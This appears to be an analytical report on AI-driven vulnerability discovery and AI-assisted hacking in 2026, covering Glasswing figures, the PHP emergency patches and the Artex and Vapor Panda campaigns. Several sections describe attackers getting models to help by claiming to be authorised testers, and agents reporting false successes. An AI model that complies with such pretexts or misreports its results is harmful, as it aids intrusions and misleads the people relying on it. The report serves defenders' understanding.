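On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The later figure of 129,000 covers April to July and includes minor flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic added 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software and said that more than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. The number of serious flaws reported therefore roughly tripled between the two announcements.

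Anthropic calls the 129,000 flaws "verified", which should mean that somebody confirmed each one was real. Partners presumably confirmed the flaws in their own software, since Anthropic took the figures from a survey of them, and a bank and a browser maker may have used different standards. Many partners didn't answer the survey, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is much less reliable than the count, because companies with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer.

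Cloudflare, a partner that carries and protects traffic for many websites, reported finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla, another partner, reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's result is especially convincing because the company repaired what the model found.

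Researchers at six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, verify the flaws found in open-source software. They reproduce each flaw, reassess how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers. By 22 May they had checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved such a high rating. One real flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. It could have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine to a visitor.

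The model flags possible flaws much faster than people can check them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that, as of 2 November, outside reviewers had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them. The table shows how many were patched.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
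| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures for reported and patched flaws to an open-source security mailing list, in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The figure of 629 patches comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (30 November 2026).

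### Outside checks on the numbers

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Glasswing since April and is unimpressed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's 37,966 findings with the 217 its public ledger marked as fixed and calls the result "a staggering failure".

That comparison is unfair, because most of the 37,966 are candidates that nobody has yet checked or reported to the maintainers who would fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's own data, concluded that the criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading. It also pointed out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

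Garrity's point about the quality of Anthropic's records is better supported. The ledger lists 217 fixes, about a third of the 629 that Anthropic counts elsewhere. Garrity (2026) found the same problem in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. Depending on which list is right, maintainers have patched between 4% and 12% of the reported flaws. The number of reported flaws is also uncertain, because Garrity noticed what looked like a bug that inflates it.

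The rise in the share of reviewed candidates confirmed as valid, from 91.4% to 94.2% between 26 August and 2 November, is weak evidence that the model became more accurate. Over that period, the number of confirmed flaws rose by 1,433, but the number of reviewed candidates rose by only 1,368. Reviewers must have changed some earlier verdicts, or Anthropic must have changed how it counts.

Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A team that repaired flaws in the order Claude suggested would spend a lot of time on ones that could wait.

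By November Garrity had counted 442 CVEs, or entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, that credit Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of the flaws. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, as Garrity suspects, or maintainers may have patched them before attackers could exploit them, which was the purpose of the project. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it excludes the thousands of flaws that are still private.

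In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches when Anthropic published its May update, and he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while holding back the details. Anthropic explained that people who find a flaw conventionally give the software maker 90 days before they publish it, and that most of that time remained. This was a good answer in May, but by November the deadline had passed for everything Anthropic reported that spring, and the patched share of all reported flaws was still low.

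### The PHP flaws and "Black October"

About 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. They include Wikipedia and blogs and shops built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that could let someone without a login run programs on a server.

Both flaws were in how PHP manages memory and handles errors. If a request failed at a particular moment, PHP could keep damaged or outdated data and later use it as if it were valid. Almost every request to a PHP website passes through this code, so the flaws affected a huge number of sites and were hard to fix without breaking some of them.

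PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that one of the foundation's contractors first came across the memory problem in 2024, while fixing something that an outside audit had found. The developers suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit it but knew of no way to do so. They drafted several repairs, each with serious drawbacks, and could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

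In 2026 researchers using AI tools showed how dangerous the problem was. The foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos early in the year, but doesn't credit that scan with either discovery. On 30 July the security firm Calif began an audit under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack that used the 2024 memory problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, another security firm, reported more ways to attack it on 24 August.

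OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif, using GPT-5.6 Sol, with identifying a critical flaw, and says that Wiz discovered both flaws independently. OpenAI also said that, to its knowledge, AI had found them before attackers did. That may be true, but "found" is a generous word for the memory flaw, given the 2024 history. The developers already knew that something was wrong there, and Calif and the others proved that it was urgent.

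The repair still took ten weeks. From 11 August it was the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. PHP's maintainers wrote the patches, and OpenAI coordinated the wider effort. Cloudflare and Wiz helped prepare protections that could block attacks on websites that had not yet updated. The group planned to make the flaws public on 22 October, and companies that distribute PHP received the patch in advance so that their customers could install it as soon as that happened.

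News of the flaws leaked two days early, on 20 October, when their catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack and deleted it, but copies spread and helped others trying to write exploits, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Early the next morning Chainguard, one of the distributors, released software containing the fix before PHP released it to everyone else. Attackers could then analyse the fix to find the flaws while most websites still had no patch to install.

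Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploits justified the early release. Barnes (2026) rejects this in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, saying the reports don't hold up. The foundation had watched several supposed exploits circulate the evening before and found none that worked. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October but could not tell whether it would have worked on a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Even if Lorenc was right about the danger, the early release protected only Chainguard's customers and probably made things worse for everyone else.

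PHP brought its release forward by a day. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the packages that many people needed to install it, EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reported. The US National Security Agency issued an urgent warning, and governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline while they updated. Website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

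Security professionals had begun to call the month "Black October". *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) explains that the name refers to a series of incidents, not only to PHP. Data leaked from public schools, intruders broke into listed companies, and developers lost the use of some of their platforms. People chose the name because of the number of attacks and the level of risk. The damage was more limited, and Scribner noted that many organisations had so far avoided serious harm.

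Two days after the PHP patches came out, someone publicly disclosed another PHP flaw that could let attackers run programs on a server. This time, the developers did not have a secret ten-week head start. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that they were still preparing the fix on 19 November.

### Why finding is faster than fixing

A model can search a thousand projects at once, but each project's maintainers have to deal with their own reports. Suppose a hypothetical project has a security team of five, each working 40 hours a week. If 200 reports arrive in a week and each takes an hour to triage, triage would take all 200 of the team's hours and leave none for repairs.

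Now suppose an AI tool halves the team's triage time, leaving 100 hours a week for repairs. If 20 of the 200 reports are real and each repair takes ten hours to write, test and coordinate, the team can fix ten flaws a week while the other ten join the queue. If easier bug-hunting then doubles the number of reports to 400, triage takes up all 200 hours again.

PHP's real figures are smaller, but most of the reports its team handles also don't lead to a published vulnerability. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) counted 15 published vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October, and 106 closed reports that described something that wasn't a vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or could not be reproduced. Daubois wrote that ruling out a false crash report takes as long as confirming a real bug. The sender of a false report may have spent only a few minutes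 and some tokens on it.

Repairs are slow for other reasons too. Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. A maintainer may have to change code that thousands of other programs depend on, as PHP's developers did, and only a few people may understand that code well enough to fix it. AI can draft the patch, but someone still has to review it. The Hacker News cites work by the security firms 1Password and Veracode showing that such patches can introduce new flaws.

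Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they could keep up. Anthropic then has to hold back confirmed flaws, and in May it had 827 serious ones waiting. Waiting also wasted much of the effort spent finding and checking some flaws. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and between September and November the number of flaws marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600.

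### False reports from the free scanner

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free, opt-in service for open-source projects. No person checks the findings before the maintainers receive them, which removes the queue at Anthropic but gives the maintainers more triage to do.

The early results from cURL, the data-transfer tool, are discouraging. VulnCheck reported that cURL's maintainers had found that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. The maintainers therefore confirmed 24% of the reports they had assessed, whereas outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked for Anthropic.

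The gap probably exaggerates the difference. cURL is one project, and its maintainers have searched it so thoroughly that few easy flaws can be left. They may also be stricter than an outside firm about what counts as a vulnerability. Of five earlier findings from Mythos, they judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a vulnerability. The scanner might get much better results on a neglected project, though such a project is less likely to have someone who can check them.

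A false alarm rate that suits a large company can be too high for a volunteer. At cURL's rate, a maintainer who needs an hour for each report would spend about four hours reviewing reports for every real flaw, before starting on the repair. That could be worthwhile for a critical flaw, but it is a poor use of a volunteer's time when the result is six low-severity flaws.

### What help maintainers get

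The most useful help includes people as well as tools. Under Patch the Planet, engineers from Trail of Bits check reports, remove duplicates, reassess severity and write patches before passing the work on, according to TestingCatalog. Projects also receive ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for OpenAI's models. In its first week, the programme produced 64 pull requests and 51 reported issues across 19 projects, CyberMaterial reported. Maintainers can review the proposed fix in a pull request instead of having to write one themselves.

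PHP has had more help than most projects. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the 2024 audit. In May 2026, a grant from Alpha-Omega, a programme that funds open-source security, paid for a new security team. Anthropic has since partnered with the programme to help maintainers with triage. The PHP Foundation hired one developer in July to handle security reports and another in September to make PHP more robust. It also uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

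The amounts are small for a language that most of the web depends on. Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* noted that the person leading the new team has a six-month post. The foundation says it could not have put several people on the October flaws full time without its funding. Most open-source projects have no foundation, and there a flaw like PHP's might have stayed in the queue much longer.

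### The race after a patch comes out

Attackers can work out which flaw a patch fixes by comparing the program's old and new versions. This is far easier than finding the flaw without the patch, and Anthropic warns that models like Mythos greatly cut the time and cost of turning a flaw into an exploit. Once a patch is released, each website owner has to install it before an attacker exploits the flaw.

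In July 2026 the security firm Searchlight Cyber published details of a flaw in WordPress. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that attacks were under way by July 20th, the following week. A business that updates its website once a month could easily still have been vulnerable when they began.

Finders try to slow attackers down by keeping the details private. Besides the 90 days for the software's maker, they usually give users about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing a full account. This works best when a patch attracts little attention. With PHP, attackers could tell where to look from the emergency release, the government warnings and the deleted video.

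Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws in January 2027. Speed matters because other people with similar models may find the same flaw. Calif and OpenAI reported PHP's memory problem on the same day, and criminals could have found it next. But PHP's whole security staff took 71 days to repair it, so a strict 30-day limit would have run out on 10 September, nearly six weeks before users could install a fix. A shorter deadline makes sense for flaws that are simple to fix, but Anthropic would need to make exceptions for the hardest ones.

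### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Optimists argue that defenders have full access to their own code and can search it before release, and that once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it. Anthropic expects this to make software far safer in the end, but acknowledges that there are new risks while flaws are found quickly and patched slowly.

The argument is fairly convincing for well-staffed software companies. Mozilla, for example, has the code, engineers who understand it and a browser that can update itself on users' computers. In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over twenty times as many as Anthropic then knew had been patched through its reports to open-source projects. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Attackers using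 the same model would then have found fewer flaws to exploit.

A hospital is in a different position because it buys nearly all its software. Suppose a hospital updates its systems on one night a month, when it can safely stop some of the machines. Its suppliers begin using AI and go from sending 20 patches a month to 100. That increase is realistic, since one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The hospital still has one night and the same staff. Each patch it puts off now points attackers to a hole they might not have known about.

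Whether the hospital is better off depends on whether attackers would have found those holes anyway. They probably would have found many of them before long, since downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. In that case, the patches help the hospital, but only if it manages to install them.

Old equipment gets even less from AI bug-hunting because nobody writes patches for it. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the October fix. Not all of these systems are necessarily vulnerable, but security researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. A water company with a control panel from 2015 may have a similar problem if the manufacturer has stopped supporting it or gone out of business.

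The owners of such systems can still reduce the danger by disconnecting them from the internet, filtering the traffic that reaches them or replacing them. Anthropic also recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logging, because these measures work even when a patch is late. All of this takes staff time, and small hospitals and water companies have very little of it.

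## Intrusions in which hackers are known to have used AI

Hackers have used AI to break into foreign ministries and South Korean financial firms, and to attack the European Commission. In the best-documented cases, AI agents did most of the technical work, while a person set the goals and occasionally stepped in. The number of organisations the hackers broke into is less clear, because reports often count every organisation they attacked. Some of the most alarming attacks of 2026, such as the one that spoiled food in European grocery stores, may not have involved AI.

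### How investigators detect the use of AI

A victim's own records may not show whether an intruder used AI. If a ministry discovers that an intruder tried 3,000 passwords in ten minutes and then copied its email, an AI agent could have done this, but so could a simple script that works through a list. Hackers were using such scripts long before ChatGPT.

The attackers' tools and logs are much better evidence. CrowdStrike obtained some in October 2026 because a group it calls Vapor Panda intermittently left the server that controlled its AI agents open to the internet. The server exposed the group's tools, target lists and transcripts of the agents' work. Some instructions in the transcripts were in Chinese, labeled "human instruction" and timestamped in China Standard Time, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

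Those transcripts would be hard to explain if the hackers had not used AI. They are weaker evidence of who the hackers were, since anyone can set a computer's clock to Chinese time, and of what the hackers achieved. An AI agent may report a success that never happened, so investigators still have to check the victims' systems.

Malicious software can contain similar evidence. Google analysed PROMPTSPY, a program that uses an AI model to interpret the state of an infected device and generate commands for it. An investigator with a copy can tell from the code that it relies on AI, but not how many people it has harmed.

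AI companies can often look up what a hacker asked their models to do, and when. These records are the best evidence of how a hacker divided the work between people and AI. But each company sees only the use of its own models, and no company has records if a hacker runs a downloaded model on their own computer. For example, CrowdStrike could not confirm which commercial model Vapor Panda used alongside DeepSeek.

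Investigators without logs or company records must judge by the intruder's behaviour. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), in which "super intelligence" seems to mean AI agents in general, lists some typical signs of AI use. They include very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords. Changing a failed request is better evidence than speed alone, because a simple script would usually move on to the next item in its list.

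Some attacks also contain the name of the hackers' tool, for example in the label that a program sends to a website to identify itself. The FBI warns that hackers may change or fake these labels. A missing name therefore doesn't rule out a tool, and a hacker could add a false name to mislead investigators.

An incident's date is very weak evidence that hackers used AI. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about Artex, the AI tool that Vapor Panda used. A Microsoft 365 outage and an hours-long halt to flights affected Americans that week, and large banks had problems the following Monday. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that officials had not linked any of the outages to Artex, to AI more generally or to a cyberattack. Technical faults explained several of them.

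### Anthropic's report of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. The hackers persuaded Claude to help partly by posing as security firm employees carrying out defensive tests.

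Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Such percentages are hard to interpret. If a spy spends ten minutes choosing a ministry to target and an agent then searches its network for ten hours, the agent has done 98% of the work by time, even though the spy made the most important decision.

Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or described public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic was in a good position to know this, but it didn't name the victims, which made its account hard for outsiders to verify.

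The criminal who attacked seventeen organisations with Claude Code earlier that year had shown that one person could manage many break-ins. By 2026 hackers were also running several agents at once, with up to eight in an attack on Taiwan's government. This saves time because one agent can search for files while another looks for a way into the next computer. More agents do not necessarily cause more damage, because an attack that uses eight can still fail.

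### What Artex is

Artex is software that directs AI agents through the steps of a penetration test or an attack. It has no AI model of its own. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), users connect it to an outside model such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi and describe their goal in ordinary language. Planning agents divide the goal into tasks, and worker agents carry them out and report back.

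If the web shop from earlier hired a tester to find out whether strangers can read its customers' orders, the tester could give Artex that goal. One agent might list the shop's public pages while another examined how the login works. If a third noticed that changing an order number showed someone else's order, the planning agents could have the others check whether the invoice page had the same flaw. The tester would then write a report for the shop.

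A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published Artex on GitHub, where anyone could download it. The FBI gives the publication date as July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives it as August. Autumn-27 said the tool was for authorised tests within agreed limits. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500–2,000 GitHub users had starred it, which is roughly like bookmarking a page.

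Attackers adopted Artex easily because it works just as well without the system owner's permission. A developer could make such a tool check for permission, perhaps by requiring users to put a code on the website they want to test. But anyone can edit an open-source program, so an attacker could remove the check.

On 8 October, after reports of attacks, Autumn-27 made Artex unavailable on GitHub and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Other people had already made copies and modified versions, so this could not stop it from spreading. There is also a commercial version, Artex Pro.

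Artex doesn't work without an AI model, so the models could have been a second barrier. But the FBI found that attackers mostly connect it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, fairly capable and show no obvious safeguards when a user describes the work as penetration testing. Stricter models don't always refuse either. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report on four hacking groups that used Claude and DeepSeek between May and August, often claiming that their work was authorised.

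Other attackers steal access to AI models. Amazon found that Chinese-linked groups were using Artex to steal the keys that let companies' programs use AI models, Greig reported. The groups then used the stolen keys to search for more keys, so their victims paid for the AI. Such theft could also undermine trusted access, because a thief with a vetted hospital's key might get the hospital's reduced restrictions. This risk is a good reason for Anthropic to make approved users replace their keys every week.

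By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control pages open to the internet. That suggests wide use, but it doesn't show how many attackers use Artex, because some of the pages may belong to students practising on home networks, and careful spies would hide theirs.

### Attacks with Artex before Vapor Panda

South Korean financial firms were among the first known victims. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, describes a campaign in which the attackers stole data. The FBI said about 67,000 people were affected. The evidence that AI was involved is strong because, according to Bot Mutiny, researchers found records of Claude Code sessions in folders the attacker had left open. The attacker's identity is less clear.

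Hackers compromised the cloud backup service of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. This gave them access to more than 2,250 customer accounts, according to the FBI, though they may have taken data from far fewer. Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which warns organisations about security flaws, was hacked in September. DIVD said that an AI agent acting on its own used two zero-days and had full control of a machine within 12 minutes of getting in. Bot Mutiny reported that the attack generated more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts.

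DIVD's account is especially interesting because it comes from a victim. It also reports zero-days, whereas the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, said in November that none of the weaknesses it saw these tools exploit were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two accounts could both be true if the Dutch attack was unusual, or if its zero-days were new examples of a familiar kind of mistake. But installing every patch doesn't guarantee that an organisation is safe from these tools.

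### Vapor Panda

The largest well-documented campaign began on 17 October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a China-linked group active since 2021. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included several foreign ministries, the offices of a European country's president and prime minister, telecoms companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power.

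CrowdStrike's figures for the campaign's success vary greatly, depending on what they count.

| Organisations | Number |
|---|---|
| Targeted | More than 200 |
| Breached, including cases where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence | About 140 |
| Confirmed activity by the hackers after they got in | 9 |
| Attempts to guess or find login details, besides those nine | At least 12 |

Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reported 140 confirmed or probable breaches, which CrowdStrike said was about 70% of the targets. CrowdStrike didn't say how many were confirmed. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) instead emphasised the nine organisations where CrowdStrike had confirmed what the hackers did next.

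Both numbers can be right. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that the group needs very few resources to attack many targets and leave a web shell on each. A web shell is a small program that lets a hacker control a web server remotely. A ministry with a web shell on its public website has suffered a breach, but the intruder may never have reached its internal email. Nine is therefore a minimum for serious intrusions, while 140 is an estimate that includes some much less serious ones.

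CrowdStrike found that the hackers had got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably breached a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. They installed a backdoor, a hidden program that would let them return, at the nine organisations.

AI did most of the step-by-step work, but a person directed it. The operator told the agents which passwords to extract, for example, and stepped in at decision points. The agents tried several routes at once and changed their approach when one failed. In CrowdStrike's experience, a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour. With Artex, the rate could exceed 1,500.

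That is almost 40 times as many commands, but it does not necessarily mean proportionally more progress, since an agent might try twenty commands and learn from the failures where a skilled intruder would carefully choose one. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. This would have cost $35,000 at the price Forrester listed for Mythos Preview, which helps explain why the hackers mostly used DeepSeek.

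The campaign also depended on the victims' ordinary carelessness. The operator gave an agent a copy of a Greek government body's mail server directory from 2022, which contained security keys that nobody seemed to have replaced since. The agent used them to pose as an administrator and read people's email. Replacing the keys at any time in those four years would have blocked this route, however good the AI model was.

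Vapor Panda was already an experienced espionage group, so its campaign shows that AI can help capable hackers attack more targets. It is weak evidence for the FBI's statement that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. The FBI's statement may also be true, since the agents do so much of the work, but showing this would require cases in which the attackers were known to have limited skills.

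### Break-ins within minutes

Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published the day after CrowdStrike's report, covers several hacking groups that used Artex or similar tools. One China-linked group got deep into a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes, Sabin reported. The FBI says that in some other intrusions, hackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

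These are the fastest cases, and most attacks probably take longer. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours in the test on AISI's Zero Energy network. These intrusions were much faster, probably because many real networks are easier to attack. The security team in CISA's test disconnected every affected machine within 20 minutes, which could still be too slow against a 15-minute intrusion.

On 16 November, Google reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out a fully automated AI cyberattack. The group used an AI system called exploit_agent, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). It was the first time Google had observed attackers using AI both to find and to exploit flaws without human help, according to *Google Warns of Faster AI Cyberattacks* (Kinchlow, 2026).

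The first case Google observed may not have been the first to occur. Two months before Google's report, DIVD had attributed the September attack on its network to an autonomous agent. "Fully automated" refers to the search and the break-in, but a person presumably still decided to start the attack and would use whatever it obtained.

Kinchlow also mentioned an AI-assisted campaign that, according to research cited by Google, compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The 26 seconds probably cover only the break-ins. Hackers could spend a week finding 11 servers with the same flaw, then use an ordinary script to attack all of them almost at once. The figure is a useful warning to anyone who plans to respond by hand, but it doesn't show how much AI sped up the whole operation.

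In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's researchers described attackers who took over a cloud system and had AI agents plan, build and run a campaign to steal large numbers of login details. All of this took less than six hours. A human team would probably need days to write and test the software for such a campaign.

The title of that article comes from John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, who said that all attackers can now be assumed to use AI "in some capacity". This seems a sensible assumption for defenders, but it is little help in estimating how many break-ins depend on AI, because a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a scam email would count as using it.

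### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, detected an attack on its systems on 22 October and confirmed it publicly on 19 November. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called it an "AI-generated cybercampaign" (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). It was the first attack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

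The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including those for pay, leave and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days (Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission took several services offline to protect them, so its own response caused some of the disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. However, the Commission notified some affected individuals, which suggests the attackers may have accessed some personal data.

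The Commission has confirmed the use of AI tools but has not named them or said how much of the work they did. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, had identified the link to Artex, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). CERT-EU was in a good position to know, so Artex was probably involved, but the public can't check the evidence.

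The Commission has not named an attacker. It detected the attack during the 11 days that CrowdStrike described, when Vapor Panda was using Artex against European governments. But anyone can download Artex, and many others had it by then, so its use in the attack is weak evidence that Vapor Panda was responsible.

### Attacks without good evidence of AI

News reports often mention other recent attacks alongside these. One night around the start of November, hackers tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery stores. The attacks also affected French blood banks, which need refrigeration to protect blood samples and products.

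A hacker could attack dozens of stores in one night without AI if the stores used the same control system with the same weakness. A short script could then change the temperature in all of them.

The attackers' identity is also uncertain. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, told Sabin that a state was probably behind the attacks and that Russia was "a reasonable first suspect". Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne noted that Russian-aligned hackers had previously claimed attacks on European refrigeration. Others suspect Iran, partly because American investigators think it was behind similar attacks on freezers at US military bases over the summer.

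Investigators attribute the $6.3 billion theft from Binance to North Korean hackers. The evidence of automation, from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, concerns how they moved the money and covered their tracks afterwards, not how they broke in.

Hackers also attacked American water systems during the summer of 2026. Mike Searight, an adviser to the security company Elisity, compared these attacks with the ones on refrigerators and told Sabin that "nobody looked until it made the news." The neglect he described is enough to explain many attacks on such equipment. An attacker hardly needs an AI agent to take over pump controls that are open to the internet and still have their default password.

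Future attacks on refrigerators or pumps could still involve AI, because these systems are poorly protected and Artex is good at finding neglected equipment. But a grocery chain that blames AI for the November attacks might buy an expensive AI security product instead of disconnecting its freezers from the internet.

### Reports from companies that sell protection

Most of the evidence for AI-assisted attacks comes from companies that sell security products or services. CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda's operators told their AI agents to look for Windows computers without its Falcon sensor. The report is useful for understanding what attackers try to avoid, but it also helps CrowdStrike promote Falcon. Google sells incident response through its Mandiant business, and Amazon and Microsoft also sell security services.

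These companies also know more than almost anyone else, because their software runs on so many computers and victims call them after a break-in. They would risk their reputations by inventing a campaign. It is safer, and more tempting, to lead with the fastest time or the largest number, such as 200 targets instead of nine confirmed intrusions.

Government alerts are only partly independent of outside research. The FBI's November alert cites such research for many of its claims, and its list of the attackers' methods includes searching for computers without CrowdStrike's Falcon software. A claim that appears in both a CrowdStrike report and an FBI alert may therefore come from a single source. The FBI's December notice draws on the bureau's own investigations and on reports from victims, but it focuses on how to recognise attacks and doesn't confirm CrowdStrike's list of victims.

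The victims' accounts are valuable because the Commission and DIVD, which both reported that attackers had used AI against them, don't sell protection against it. No government or victim had publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's account of Vapor Panda by early November, according to Bot Mutiny. This isn't surprising, since foreign ministries rarely disclose that spies have read their email.

AI companies have mixed incentives when they report misuse of their models. Anthropic could use its November 2025 report to show that it watches for misuse, but it also had to admit that Claude had helped spies. Because that admission is embarrassing, it is more credible than a report that only makes a rival's model look dangerous.

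### How much of this is cyber warfare

Vapor Panda's campaign was espionage, which governments carried out against each other's foreign ministries long before AI. In most of the other state-backed attacks with good evidence of AI use, the known harm was stolen data or access that could be used to steal it. These attacks don't yet fit the faster and more dangerous kind of "cyber warfare" that Sabin's article described, a term that suggests states are using hacking to cause damage, as they might with weapons.

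The refrigerator attacks come closer to warfare because they destroyed food and threatened medical supplies. But there is no clear evidence that the attackers used AI, and nobody has established that a state ordered the attacks. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that AI lets state-backed spies break into more places in less time.

This could still make a war more dangerous. A spy who can read files on a power company's network may also be able to shut down some of its computers, and a government might keep that access for years in case of a conflict. With AI agents, a small team could maintain access to hundreds of organisations at once, which used to take far more people.

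The NCSC says that Artex and similar tools are easy to detect because they make so many attempts. A spy who wants to stay hidden in a power company for years might therefore use AI to get in and then continue by hand. The NCSC warns that future versions of the tools may be stealthier.

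## Whether AI is behind the rise in attacks

Reports of hacking rose steeply in the autumn of 2026. AI probably caused part of the rise, but it is hard to say how much, because the best count doesn't record whether the hackers used AI. That count comes from Japan, where companies reported break-ins about nine times as often in early October as in the spring. British and American officials have looked more directly for hackers' use of AI, but they describe the increase without giving figures.

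### Japan's 830 reports

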